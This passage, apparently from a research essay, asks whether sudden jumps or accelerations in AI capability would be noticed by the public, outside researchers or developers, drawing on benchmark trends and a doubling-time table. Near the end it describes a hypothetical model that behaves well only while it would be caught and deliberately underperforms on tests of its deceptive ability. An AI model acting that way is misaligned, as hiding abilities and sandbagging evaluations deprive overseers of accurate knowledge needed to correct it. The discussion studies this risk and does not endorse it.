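The public can miss any kind of jump in capability if the developer keeps the model secret. GPT-4 existed for seven months before its release, and the argument for continuity allows for such delays. Christiano himself expects usefulness to grow smoothly inside companies, while "arbitrary decisions about when to release something" determine the size of the steps that customers see.

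Outside researchers who can run the model are very unlikely to miss a jump in general ability. Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, so a jump as large as the one in chess, equal to five years of progress, would add 70 points. That is about ten times the width of the confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro, which was about 7 points. Researchers could miss such a jump if they relied on saturated tests. On the scale Ho and colleagues use, five years of progress would raise a score of 98% on a typical benchmark only to 99.9%, but would raise a score of 12% to 68%. Researchers are more likely to miss a jump when the ability is new or narrow, or when the test software hinders the model.

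An acceleration is harder to recognise because no single step has to be unusual. Suppose Christiano is right about continuity, and the time AI takes to double its output falls from 12 months to 6, then 3, and so on. The table shows how far a developer's newest model would be ahead of its newest public model if it always waited three months to release a model.

| Time for AI output to double | Developer's lead after three months |
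|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 6 weeks | 4 times |

Progress is continuous throughout, and the developer sees no jump. Outsiders still fall further behind, and they need several releases to be sure that the trend has changed. Greenblatt's mechanism doesn't help hide an acceleration, because if large discoveries came twice as often, new records would eventually come faster too.

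The developer doesn't have to wait for a model's release to test it, and can run as many tests as its budget allows. Its staff are very unlikely to miss a jump in general ability equal to several years of progress, because they use the model for their own work. They could more easily miss an ability they never thought to try, or underestimate a training method because they stopped improving it after an early success.

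Yudkowsky describes how a developer could miss a jump even during testing. A model that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to behave well, because its developer would probably catch it, but it would lose that reason once it was confident of hiding everything. A small gain in the ability to deceive could therefore change its behaviour suddenly, and the model might also deliberately do badly on tests of that ability. This argument is still hypothetical. Experiments have shown that models often recognise tests, but not that a model has concealed years of progress.

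A developer can notice an acceleration months before anyone else and still not know how large it is. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied widely even though METR had access to the company's staff and records.
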